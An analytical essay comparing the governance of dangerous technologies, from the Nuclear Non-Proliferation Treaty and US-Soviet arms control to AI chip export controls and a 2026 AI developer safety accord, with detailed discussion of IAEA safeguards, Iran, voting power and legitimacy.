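# From Nuclear Treaties to AI Developer Coalitions: How the Governance of Dangerous Technology Narrowed

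## The four regimes and how to compare them

Governments have controlled dangerous technologies by treaty, by bargains with rivals and by domestic law, and more recently companies have begun to write rules for themselves. A governance regime is the set of rules, bodies and procedures that control a technology, together with the parties that make and obey them. Over time, the four regimes compared here have narrowed from nearly all states to a few companies. Nearly every state belongs to the nuclear non-proliferation regime, which rests on a 1968 treaty. Two states, the US and the Soviet Union, concluded the arms control agreements that began in 1972. One government, that of the US, has restricted exports of AI chips since 2022. In September 2026, executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

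A simple reading of the four regimes in order is that control of dangerous technology has passed from nearly all states to two, then to one, and then to a few companies. This claim is about scope, meaning which parties have a say in the rules and which must follow them, not how many people the technology can hurt.

The four regimes only roughly form a narrowing series. They overlap, since the non-proliferation treaty was in force before the first US-Soviet agreement and remains in force now. The number of parties also rises in the last step, from one government to six companies, so if anything narrowed there, it was the kind of party that has a say.

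### The regimes in outline

Non-proliferation means keeping a weapon from spreading to states that do not have it. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, five states may keep nuclear weapons while they negotiate on disarmament. More than 180 other states have renounced nuclear weapons under the treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that no state diverts nuclear material to weapons, using a system of declarations, accounting and inspections called safeguards.

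Arms control covers limits on weapons that rivals already have or could soon build. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin gave the best-known account of its logic in 1961, writing that even enemies share "strong elements of mutual interest in the avoidance of a war" (quoted in Moodie and Zhang, *Bolstering Arms Control in a Contested Geopolitical Environment*). The US and the Soviet Union acted on that interest in 1972 with a treaty on missile defences and an interim agreement on long-range nuclear weapons. Later treaties followed, with Russia replacing the Soviet Union after 1991. The last, New START, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, and its term ran to February 2026.

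An export control requires a seller to obtain a government licence before sending listed goods, software or technology abroad. *How to control?*, a chapter of an online course on arms control, describes export controls as the usual tool of non-proliferation and lists five groups of states that coordinate them, including the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The chip controls, by contrast, began in October 2022 when the US Department of Commerce, acting on its own authority, started to require licences for sales of the most advanced AI chips to China.

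Under self-regulation, an industry's members write and apply their own rules and can change them. AI companies have published safety pledges since 2023, and the White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is the most prominent joint one. The signatories came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA. The first five are frontier developers, companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. NVIDIA is best known for its chips. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the two-page text provides for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. It creates no new regulatory requirements. Because President Trump also signed it, the accord is not pure self-regulation, though he told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

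### Number of actors

The number of parties involved in governing a technology depends on which of at least three groups is counted. Rule-makers decide the rules, rule-takers must follow them, and affected parties bear the consequences. These groups can differ in size by orders of magnitude.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that the IAEA has 178 member states, but only 35 of them sit on its Board of Governors at any time. The Board approves the agreements under which inspectors work and decides whether to report a state to the UN Security Council. Thirteen seats go to states with advanced nuclear technology, and the General Conference of all members elects the other 22 for two-year terms. For these purposes, the rule-makers are the 35 states on the Board, and the rule-takers are the well over a hundred states that have accepted inspections.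 The affected parties include everyone who would live near a war made possible by an undetected weapons programme, whether or not their government joined the agency.

A fair test of whether governance narrowed has to count the same group in each regime, and it is easy to switch groups midway. "Nearly all states" is roughly the number of rule-takers under the NPT, but "one" is the number of rule-makers for the chip controls. The chip controls have far more rule-takers, including the companies that must apply for licences.

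Regimes with the same number of members can have different kinds of rules. Scholars had often defined "multilateral" simply as coordination among three or more states. The political scientist John Ruggie objected in *Multilateralism* (1992) that this definition would include the trade system that Hjalmar Schacht built for Nazi Germany in the 1930s. Germany negotiated a separate deal with each partner, fixing goods, quantities and prices case by case. Even if these deals had covered the whole world, they would still have been bilateral bargains, each shaped by what Germany could extract from that partner.

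For Ruggie, an arrangement is multilateral if it rests on "generalized" principles of conduct, meaning rules that apply to a class of actions regardless of who is involved or what suits them at the time. Under the most-favoured-nation rule in trade, the standard example, two states may negotiate a tariff cut between themselves, but each must then extend it to all the other members.

Kahler (1992) adds in *Multilateralism with small and large numbers* that the US opposed bilateral and discriminatory arrangements after 1945 partly because people believed such arrangements strengthened the hold of the powerful over the weak. A weak state has little leverage when it bargains alone with a strong one, but it can appeal to a general rule.

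Ruggie's distinction does not depend on the number of participants. A licensing system can cover dozens of countries and still sort them individually according to the interests of the government that runs it. Six companies can adopt the same rules for all six, which is general treatment within a very small group, although Ruggie had states in mind rather than firms. The NPT is hard to classify because it has almost universal membership but two classes of member.

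### Concentration of authority

Counting heads makes a committee of equals look the same as a committee with one boss. Concentration of authority means how unevenly the rule-makers share decision-making power, and a formula from the study of markets puts a number on it. Students of world politics have borrowed from that field before: *The Balance of Global Public and Private Power* recounts how the theorist Kenneth Waltz counted powerful states in the way economists count firms, to tell a duopoly from an oligopoly. Waltz's count gives each great power the same weight. A weighted count starts from each member's share of power, *s*, written as a fraction so that the shares add up to one:

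$$N = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

*N* is the effective number of decision-makers. The sum in the denominator is the probability that two units of power, drawn at random with replacement, belong to the same member.

In a body of four members with equal shares, each share is 0.25 and its square is 0.0625. The four squares add up to 0.25, and one divided by 0.25 gives an *N* of 4, the actual number of members. If one member instead holds 70 per cent and the other three hold 10 per cent each, the squares are 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. They add up to 0.52, and *N* falls to about 1.9, which means power is about as concentrated as it would be between two equal members.

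Members with no vote have a share of zero and add nothing to the sum. With equal votes, the IAEA Board therefore has an *N* of 35, not 178. *N* also depends on the period measured. If the 22 elected seats rotated evenly among the 165 states without a reserved one, *N* calculated over many years would be about 77, because every member would get a turn but 13 would never leave. Real elections are less even, so 77 is a ceiling.

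A more serious weakness of the formula is that somebody must supply the shares, and votes are a poor guide to power. In the body with shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10, the largest member wins every vote under simple majority rule, so there is really one decision-maker, although the formula gives 1.9. Under unanimity, each of the four can block any decision, so they have equal power to stop one. US-Soviet arms control worked by consensus, so it is reasonable to give each side a share of one half, which makes *N* equal to 2.

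The calculation excludes informal influence. A state may pay much of a body's budget, a company's lawyers may write the first draft, or several members may always vote as a bloc. Outsiders can sometimes find evidence of such influence, but there is no agreed way to convert it into shares.

*N* also measures only how evenly a regime's members share power, and doesn't count the parties they left out. If the six companies behind the White House Accord had equal say, the accord would score 6, compared with 2 for US-Soviet arms control and 1 for the chip controls. It would correctly rank as the least concentrated of the three by this measure, however many parties it excluded.

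### Bindingness

Bindingness is how far a commitment constrains the party that made it. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) divides the legal side of bindingness into three dimensions, each a matter of degree.

Obligation is high when a rule is legally binding and other parties can bring legal claims and seek remedies after a breach. Abbott and colleagues hold that such an obligation differs in kind from one that rests on morality alone. The White House Accord appears to be of the second kind, since Mascellino reports that Trump called it morally binding.

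Precision is high when the text leaves little room for reasonable disagreement about what a party must do. New START's warhead ceiling is precise. Abbott and colleagues cite Article VI of the NPT, under which the parties undertake to pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith, as an example of vague treaty language.

Delegation is high when the parties have authorised someone else, such as a court, arbitrator or agency, to interpret and apply the rules. Without delegation, each party decides for itself what vague rules require of it.

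The three dimensions vary independently. Abbott and colleagues rate the US-Soviet arms treaties high on obligation, high on precision and low on delegation. The two sides wrote exact legal limits but settled disputes themselves, through commissions of their own officials. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a declaration on European security and cooperation, was fairly precise but expressly not legally binding. Adding the three ratings into one score would be a mistake. *The Concept of International Delegation* points out that precision can indicate high legalization and low delegation at once, because the more exactly a text settles a question, the less remains for a third party to decide.

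These ratings describe the rules, not how well parties obey them. Abbott and colleagues left compliance out of the definition so that researchers could ask whether harder law produces more of it. When Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, for example, the treaty's text remained just as precise.

The regimes can also be compared by whom their rules bind. Abbott and colleagues take domestic statutes and regulations as the model of hard law, with clear duties and courts or agencies to apply them. By that standard, one government's export rule can bind a chip company more tightly than a treaty among 190 states binds any of them. But the export rule hardly binds the government that wrote it, which can change it without asking another state. Rules made by fewer parties are therefore not necessarily weaker, though they may well change faster.

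A comparison of the regimes should cover how hard each is to leave, as well as the three legal dimensions. Most arms control agreements let a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. Abbott and colleagues argue that this clause weakens the obligation, especially because the party itself decides whether the condition is met. They add that the drafters meant the clause to restrain withdrawal, since without it some states might have claimed a right to leave whenever they liked.

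How hard a commitment is to leave depends on the consequences of leaving as well as the legal right to do so. A party that walks out may face sanctions, lose access to trade or technology, or prompt its rival to rearm. Two commitments with the same withdrawal clause can therefore differ greatly in how hard they are to leave, and a pledge with no legal force can still be hard to abandon if customers or governments care about it.

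### Legitimacy

A regime can bind tightly without having the right to do so. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two senses of "legitimate". An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, which includes making rules and penalizing disobedience. It is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it has this right. An institution can have either kind of legitimacy without the other. A survey can measure whether people believe an institution has the right to rule, but showing that it does have that right requires an argument.

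The right to govern could come from consent, good results or fair procedure. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2010) describes these as three kinds of legitimacy. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from the participation and representation of the governed, from output legitimacy, which comes from rules that solve the problem. Schmidt adds throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether decision-makers work efficiently and openly, answer for their decisions and consult those with a stake.

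Treaties traditionally derive their legitimacy from the consent of states, but Buchanan and Keohane think consent is not enough. Many governments that sign are not themselves legitimate, so they have no legitimacy to pass on. A weak democracy may sign because staying out would be ruinous, as with the World Trade Organization, and consent under that pressure does not count for much. A democratic government also answers to its own citizens, not to foreigners whom the rules affect. Buchanan and Keohane still presume that a global institution needs the continuing consent of democracies that respect rights, but they require more than that consent.

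They also ask whether the institution avoids serious injustice, does what it says it does, and provides benefits that people could not otherwise get. An existing body's claim weakens if a feasible alternative would provide much greater benefits and the transition would not be too disruptive. This comparison can strengthen a small regime's claim as well as weaken it. Two superpowers that agree to limit their missiles may be the only parties able to do so, and requiring universal consent could prevent any limit.

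Buchanan and Keohane wrote about bodies such as the Security Council and the World Trade Organization, so applying their standard to a group of companies stretches it. Their account of accountability still applies fairly well, since it requires only a standard, information about whether the institution meets it, and someone able to impose a penalty. They note that the World Bank has long had all three but was accountable mainly to its largest donor countries, not to the people its decisions affected. An AI company whose managers report to a committee of its own board raises the same question of who holds whom to account.

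Outsiders often lack the information to tell whether an institution is delivering what it promised, but they can more easily see whether it is withholding that information. Buchanan and Keohane therefore treat a persistent refusal to provide it as reason enough to presume that the institution is illegitimate.

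## The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

### The Baruch Plan

The first serious proposal for governing nuclear technology would have removed it entirely from national control. In early 1946 a US panel under David Lilienthal, strongly influenced by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, recommended an international Atomic Development Authority. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the authority would have owned and run all uranium mining, processing, conversion and enrichment. Inspectors would have had less to do than under a system of national plants, because a government that wanted a bomb would first have had to seize a facility, which would have been obvious to everyone.

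Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman sent to negotiate at the United Nations, accepted most of this and added enforcement. The Department of Energy's history *Negotiating International Control* quotes his demand for "immediate and certain" punishment of violators. Under his plan, no member of the UN Security Council, which can order sanctions or authorise force, could veto that punishment. Baruch presented the plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban nuclear weapons by treaty and only then discuss how to check compliance. Gromyko also refused to give up the veto.

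The order mattered because only the US had the bomb. Baruch's plan would have opened the Soviet Union to outside control while the Americans still held their weapons, whereas Gromyko's would have required the Americans to disarm with no assurance about anybody else. Most UN members at the time sided with Washington, so without a veto Moscow could expect to be outvoted repeatedly. A Soviet diplomat told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its policies "without any interference or control from the outside". The UN's atomic energy commission adopted the plan by ten votes to none on 30 December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a Herald Tribune report reprinted in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The plan then went to the Security Council, where Gromyko could veto it.

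A compromise on the veto probably would not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, judge that its failure was "overdetermined". The two powers had conflicting interests around the world, mistrust had grown since early 1945, and by mid-1946 the US administration had itself given up hope of international control. They also warn that this is a single case, in which one large shock might have changed the outcome.

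By 1964 the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all tested weapons, and many governments had or wanted their own reactors. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, negotiated over the following years, left nuclear plants under national ownership and relied on inspections, which Oppenheimer's group had thought insufficient.

### The bargain of 1968

Article IX of the NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify: the US, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. Because the date is fixed, no other state can ever qualify. The same five states hold the permanent seats on the UN Security Council.

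In Article I, the five nuclear-weapon states promise not to hand nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them. In Article II, all the other parties promise not to acquire or build them. Article III requires the other parties, but not the five, to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The five have since voluntarily opened some civilian plants to inspectors.

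In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to exchange technology. But the centrifuges that enrich uranium to about 4 per cent for a power station can also enrich it to 90 per cent for a bomb. The article does not mention enrichment. Iran reads it as granting a right to enrich, which the US has long disputed.

In return for forgoing nuclear weapons, the non-nuclear states also received a commitment in Article VI to negotiate disarmament in good faith. The article sets no deadline and specifies no forum for the negotiations. Agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, have been the main attempt to carry it out.

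Amending the treaty is close to impossible. An amendment needs a majority of all the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party then sitting on the IAEA's Board of Governors. Even then, it binds only the states that ratify it.

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons. North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003, also has them, bringing the total number of nuclear-armed states to nine.

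### Safeguards, and what Iraq hid from them

Safeguards are at bottom a form of bookkeeping. A state declares how much nuclear material it has and where, then reports every change. Inspectors visit, count and weigh items, take samples, and leave seals and cameras behind. For each plant they compare the books with what is physically there:

$$\text{MUF} = (B + A - R) - E$$

MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". *B* is the amount of material at the start of the period, *A* is what arrived, *R* is what left, and *E* is what inspectors measure at the end. If a plant starts with 100 kg, receives 40 kg and ships out 30 kg, it should hold 110 kg. If inspectors measure 109.2 kg, MUF is 0.8 kg.

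The measured amount of nuclear material nearly always differs from the recorded amount, since no measurement is exact. Inspectors therefore check whether the difference is larger than measurement error can explain, and how it compares with the IAEA's yardstick for one bomb, which is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. In a large plant, measurement error alone can exceed that yardstick. A 1 per cent error on 8,000 kg of plutonium a year is 80 kg, ten times the yardstick, so inspectors also need seals and cameras.

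The equation also covers only material that inspectors know about. Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted safeguards, and through the 1980s inspectors correctly found its declared material in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors the power to go anywhere in Iraq, and they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, some of it in undeclared buildings at the same site they had been visiting.

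The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including uranium mines, research that involves no nuclear material, and factories that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already on the site. They can also wipe surfaces for microscopic particles, which can show that somebody once handled enriched uranium in a now-empty room. More than 140 states have the protocol in force, but it is voluntary, so the states that worry inspectors most can decline it. Iran applied it from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016 to 2021 without ratifying it.

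After inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002, they reported no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The US and its allies still invaded in March 2003. The American team that searched the country afterwards concluded that the programme had ended in 1991, which supported the inspectors' finding.

### The supplier groups

A state without its own industry has to buy the equipment for a bomb, so sellers can act as a second check. Article III bars parties from selling nuclear material, or equipment designed to make it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards cover the material. The article doesn't list the equipment, so in 1971 a group of exporting states, now known as the Zangger Committee, began meeting to draw up a list. Exporting an item on the list "triggers" the requirement for safeguards.

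India's 1974 nuclear test exposed a gap in this arrangement. India had made the plutonium in a reactor that Canada supplied for peaceful purposes, and it had not violated the NPT because it had never joined. The main nuclear exporters then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which could include states outside the treaty, such as France at the time. Since 1992, the group's guidelines have required buyers other than the recognised nuclear-weapon states to place all their nuclear activities under safeguards. After the discoveries in Iraq, the group also added a second list, which covers goods with both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses.

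The Nuclear Suppliers Group has 48 member governments, which decide by consensus. Each applies the group's guidelines through its own licensing law, though no treaty obliges it to. Buyers outside the group have no vote. The treaty regime is the most inclusive of the four, but this much smaller group has written export rules for everyone else since the 1970s. In 2008, under heavy US pressure, the members exempted India from the requirement for full safeguards. This gave India, which had never signed the treaty, much of the nuclear trade that other states had renounced weapons to get.

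### Iran, from declaration to Security Council

Iran has gone through every stage of enforcement, some of them twice. It joined the treaty in 1970 and must declare all its nuclear material to the IAEA. From 2019, inspectors pressed it to explain uranium particles found at undeclared sites. The IAEA concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three locations, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, which had been part of a secret programme that lasted until the early 2000s.

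On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors adopted the resolution *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The Board found that Iran's failures to cooperate amounted to non-compliance and, separately, that the Agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no material to weapons. It did not find that Iran was building a bomb, but safeguards require the state to make verification possible. DW reported that Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, 11 members abstained and two did not vote, which leaves 19 of the 35 members in favour.

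The Board has to report a finding for it to reach the Security Council. It put off deciding when to report Iran, and the next day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, with the US following soon after. Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since. In late 2025, after the Board passed another resolution, Iran also cancelled an agreement on how safeguards there might resume (Davenport, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, 2025). In June 2026 the Board noted that nobody had verified Iran's declared uranium for a year and that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement unilaterally (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2026).

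On 9 September 2026 the Board reported Iran to the Council for the first time in 20 years. The vote was 23 to 3 with eight abstentions, according to the Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Russia, China and Niger voted against. With two of the Council's permanent members opposed to even the report, the Arms Control Association considers action by the Council unlikely (*IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026).

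The process had much more effect the first time, when the Council's permanent members agreed with one another. After the Board reported Iran in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium and imposed several rounds of sanctions when it did not. In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted a 3.67 per cent limit on enrichment and closer inspection, and the Council suspended its sanctions. The US left the deal in 2018, Iran later exceeded the limits, and the old sanctions came back into force in 2025.

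Inspectors in Iran now have no figure for *E*, the closing term of the accounting equation. The IAEA estimates that before the attacks Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. At 60 per cent enrichment, that would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, roughly ten times the 25 kg yardstick, though Iran would have to enrich it further to reach weapons grade. The Agency believes more than 200 kg remains at one site but cannot check. Its guidelines call for verifying such material every month.

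Iran also has a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which it told the Agency about in June 2025. Inspectors were due there on the day the bombing started. The Agency does not know exactly where the plant is, according to *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, an Associated Press report published by Naharnet.

According to the same report, Iran says it refuses access because the US president keeps threatening to strike its nuclear facilities again. It also worries that information from inspections will leak. Western governments reject this. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the US, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the November Board meeting and pointed out that the IAEA's director general sees no technical obstacle. In the preceding quarter, inspectors visited only one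 plant, the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

The Board has the stronger legal position, because a state's safeguards duties do not lapse when another state attacks it. But a list of surviving material and its locations would also help an attacker choose targets, and the NPT does not protect an inspected state from that use. The Arms Control Association calls the 2025 strikes illegal. The strikes also ended the inspections that had been the outside world's best source of information on what Iran possessed.

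### Voting power in the Security Council

The Council has 15 seats, five permanent and ten that other states fill for two-year terms. A resolution needs nine votes and no veto from a permanent member. The Shapley-Shubik index, a standard measure of voting power, uses those rules to calculate each member's share of power. If the members join the "yes" side one at a time in random order, the pivotal member is the one whose vote allows the resolution to pass. Each member's power is the fraction of all possible orders in which it is pivotal.

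An elected member is pivotal only when it joins ninth and the eight ahead of it consist of all five permanent members and exactly three of the other nine elected ones. There are 84 ways to choose those three, so the elected member's share is

$$\frac{84 \times 8! \times 6!}{15!} = \frac{4}{2145} \approx 0.19\ \text{per cent}$$

The ten elected members together have 40/2145 of the power. The five permanent members divide the remaining 2105/2145 equally, which gives each of them 421/2145, or 19.6 per cent. A permanent member is thus about 105 times as powerful as an elected one. The effective number of decision-makers is

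$$N = \frac{1}{5\left(\frac{421}{2145}\right)^2 + 10\left(\frac{4}{2145}\right)^2} \approx 5.2$$

Rotation barely changes this. Spreading the ten elected seats evenly over all the other UN members leaves *N* at about 5.2, because those seats hold so little power.

The index treats every order in which members could join a coalition as equally likely, though Russia and China often vote together. It also counts a permanent member's abstention as a veto, which the Council does not do in practice. Finally, it measures only power over the Council's vote, and states can act without one, as the US and Israel did when they bombed Iran.

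Set beside the treaty's roughly 190 parties, 5.2 is a very small number, and the regime's other bodies fall in between.

| Body | What it decides | Voting rule | Effective number of decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review conference of the NPT | Joint statements on the treaty's progress and next steps | Consensus | About 190 if every party attends |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Guidelines for nuclear exports | Consensus | 48 |
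| IAEA Board of Governors | Whether a state has broken its safeguards agreement | Majority vote | 35 |
| UN Security Council | Sanctions or force | Nine votes and no veto | 5.2 |

The treaty's parties share power most equally over the decisions that have the least effect. They have an equal say at review conferences, which can issue a document, but not in the UN Security Council, which can cut off a country's trade.

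### Leaving the treaty

Article X contains the supreme-interests withdrawal clause common in arms control agreements. A party that invokes it must give the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice and explain what extraordinary events prompted it to leave, but no one has to accept the explanation.

North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal from the treaty. It joined in 1985 but accepted safeguards only in 1992, and within months laboratory analysis showed that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. The IAEA then asked to inspect two sites that it suspected of holding nuclear waste, and in March 1993 North Korea responded by giving notice of withdrawal under Article X. It suspended the notice a day before the three-month notice period ended, and in 1994 it agreed with the US to freeze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel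 and new reactors.

That deal collapsed in late 2002. In January 2003 North Korea revived its old withdrawal notice and claimed that only one day of the notice period remained. The Security Council imposed no penalty. The other parties have never formally settled whether the withdrawal was valid, and the question hardly matters now because North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006. Sanctions followed the test, but in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored them.

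Withdrawal is attractive to a state under investigation because its safeguards agreement lasts only as long as its membership. After leaving, it can expel the inspectors and keep the plants it built as a member. In 2009 the UN Security Council affirmed that a state remains responsible for breaches it committed before leaving. It also encouraged suppliers to require the return of equipment in such cases, but neither measure prevents a state from withdrawing.

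Iran may be the next state to withdraw from the treaty. Members of its parliament debated withdrawal in November 2026, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). Azizi, a senior lawmaker, said on 23 November that several withdrawal bills were ready and awaiting a decision by the country's leadership, according to RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026). Officially, Iran told the IAEA that month that it would resume its safeguards obligations when conditions allowed. Iranian politicians have threatened to leave many times, and the threat gives Tehran leverage only while it remains a member.

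### Whether the treaty reduced proliferation

In 1963 President Kennedy feared a world in the 1970s with 15, 20 or even 25 nuclear-armed states. More than sixty years later, nine states have nuclear weapons. This contrast, which supporters of the NPT often cite, is by itself weak evidence that the treaty worked, because the forecast may have been wrong.

Comparing members with non-members does not settle the question either, because states choose whether to join. Suppose that 80 of 100 states have no interest in a bomb, and all 80 join the treaty. Of the 20 interested states, ten join and ten stay out, and five in each group start a weapons programme. About 6 per cent of the 90 members then have a programme, against 50 per cent of the ten non-members, so the treaty looks effective although it changed no state's behaviour. A fair comparison would include only the 20 interested states, where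 the rate is 50 per cent in both groups.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu's *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) estimates the effect of ratifying the NPT after accounting for the factors that lead states to ratify. States that had ratified were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is better evidence than a raw count, and it is evidence against the strongest sceptical view, that the treaty only records what its members would have done anyway.

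Statistical evidence on the treaty's effect is weaker than an experiment would be. Governments hide their private interest in a bomb, so any statistical stand-in for it is imperfect. Weapons programmes are also rare, so the coding of a few cases can affect the results a good deal. The treaty's effect is also hard to separate from American influence. West Germany and Japan joined under American protection, and Washington threatened to withdraw support from Taiwan and South Korea when it caught them working towards a bomb. The treaty presumably helped in those two cases by making such work a breach that an ally could object to. The NPT most likely restrained governments that were undecided and had something to lose. It did much less to stop Iraq or North Korea.

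### The double standard

Indian officials long called the treaty "nuclear apartheid". The charge is that five states keep the weapons they forbid to others, face no compulsory inspections, and judge violators through the Security Council. By Ruggie's test, the NPT's central prohibition is not a general rule, because it depends on which state is acting.

Defenders of the treaty have usually replied that the inequality is temporary and that Article VI is the promise to end it. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to around 12,000. But most of that fall came in the two decades after the Cold War, and all five nuclear-weapon states are now modernising their forces, while China is also expanding its arsenal quickly. In a non-binding advisory opinion in 1996, the International Court of Justice said that Article VI requires states to conclude disarmament negotiations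 as well as hold them, but it set no deadline.

A better defence of the treaty is that a state without nuclear weapons gains more when its neighbours renounce them than it loses by renouncing them itself. Brazil and Argentina are safer for both having renounced the bomb, whatever the US does with its arsenal. In Buchanan and Keohane's terms, the regime provides a benefit that its members could not easily get otherwise. That benefit can justify an unequal treaty, but it does not explain why the inequality should be permanent.

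In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely, without a vote. It had originally run for 25 years, after which a conference had to decide whether to extend it, and for how long. States without nuclear weapons could have demanded progress on disarmament as a condition of each renewal. In exchange for agreeing to the indefinite extension, they received a set of disarmament principles, a stronger review process and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. None of these was enforceable, and the Middle East zone does not exist.

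Frustration over this helped produce the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt it, with the Netherlands against and Singapore abstaining, and it took effect in 2021. It bans nuclear weapons for all its parties, which formally removes the double standard. No nuclear-armed state or NATO member has joined. Critics say it therefore disarms no one and may draw effort away from the NPT. Supporters answer that the aim is to stigmatise the weapons first, as earlier treaties did with landmines, and that the nuclear-weapon states' own approach had failed to achieve disarmament in half a century.

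The review conferences that the 1995 bargain was supposed to strengthen have stopped producing agreement. The 2015 conference failed when the US blocked a proposal about the Middle East zone, and the 2022 conference failed when Russia objected to passages on its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. On 22 May 2026, after four weeks of talks among 130 states in New York, the conference president, Do Hung Viet, announced that there was no consensus on an eight-page draft. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) traces much of the impasse to one paragraph stating that Iran can never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The US insisted on language faulting Iran, which Iran rejected. Iran also objected that the drafters had dropped an earlier condemnation of the attacks on its inspected facilities.

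Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes more narrowly that review conferences should not focus on regional issues, even if they cannot ignore them. The failure changed nothing legally, because the treaty's duties do not depend on a final document. But the parties lose the one forum in which those without nuclear weapons have equal power, though the consensus rule behind that power also lets any state block the rest.

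### The regime on the four measures

The NPT is the largest of the four regimes, with about 190 parties. Its central prohibition binds roughly 185 of them, and five can each stop enforcement.

Authority is shared almost equally in a review conference but is concentrated in the Security Council, where *N* is 5.2. The Security Council figure is the relevant one for who can punish a breach, and it is much closer to the two parties of US-Soviet arms control than to 190.

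The treaty strongly binds states without nuclear weapons. Their obligations are legal and fairly precise, and they have delegated verification to an outside agency, which can report them for obstruction even if it never finds a bomb. The five recognized nuclear-weapon states have one main duty, the vague one in Article VI, and no inspector checks whether they fulfill it. A state can formally leave with three months' notice, but it can expect far more serious consequences than that short period suggests, and only North Korea has chosen to leave.

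The regime's legitimacy rests on unusually wide consent and a plausible record of results. The regime's weakness is that it treats states unequally, and this problem has grown more serious since a nuclear-weapon state and a nuclear-armed state outside the treaty bombed facilities that were subject to inspection under it.

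## US-Soviet arms control

Neither superpower would accept any authority above it on nuclear weapons, but between 1972 and 2010 Washington and Moscow signed a series of treaties limiting their own forces. Each government expected the other to cheat if it could, so the limits they agreed on depended on what each could see of the other's weapons. In the 1970s analysts counted missile silos in satellite photographs, and by 2011 American and Russian officers were counting the warheads on each other's missiles.

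### From silos to warheads

In May 1972 President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). The first, the Interim Agreement, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, meaning silos and submarine tubes. The US could keep 1,054 silos and up to 710 tubes, and the Soviet Union about 1,600 silos and up to 950 tubes. The Americans accepted the lower numbers because they had more bombers, which the agreement did not limit, and were well ahead in fitting several warheads to one missile.

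Each side checked the other's compliance by "national technical means", the diplomatic term for satellites, radars and other equipment that a state operates from outside its rival's territory. Both promised not to interfere with this equipment or hide weapons from it. Satellite images clearly showed silos, which took months to dig, but not how many warheads each missile carried. The negotiators therefore limited launchers, and during the 1970s both sides added thousands of warheads without breaking the agreement.

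The second agreement, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, restricted defences. It allowed each side two sites with 100 interceptors apiece, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. The limit was deliberately too low to stop an attack by thousands of warheads, because a government that knows its missiles will get through has less reason to build more of them. Missile defence needs enormous radars, so each side could check compliance with this treaty by satellite too. In 1983 American analysts spotted such a radar being built near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow it. Moscow said for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space, but it admitted the breach in 1989 and then tore the radar down, without a ruling from any court or agency.

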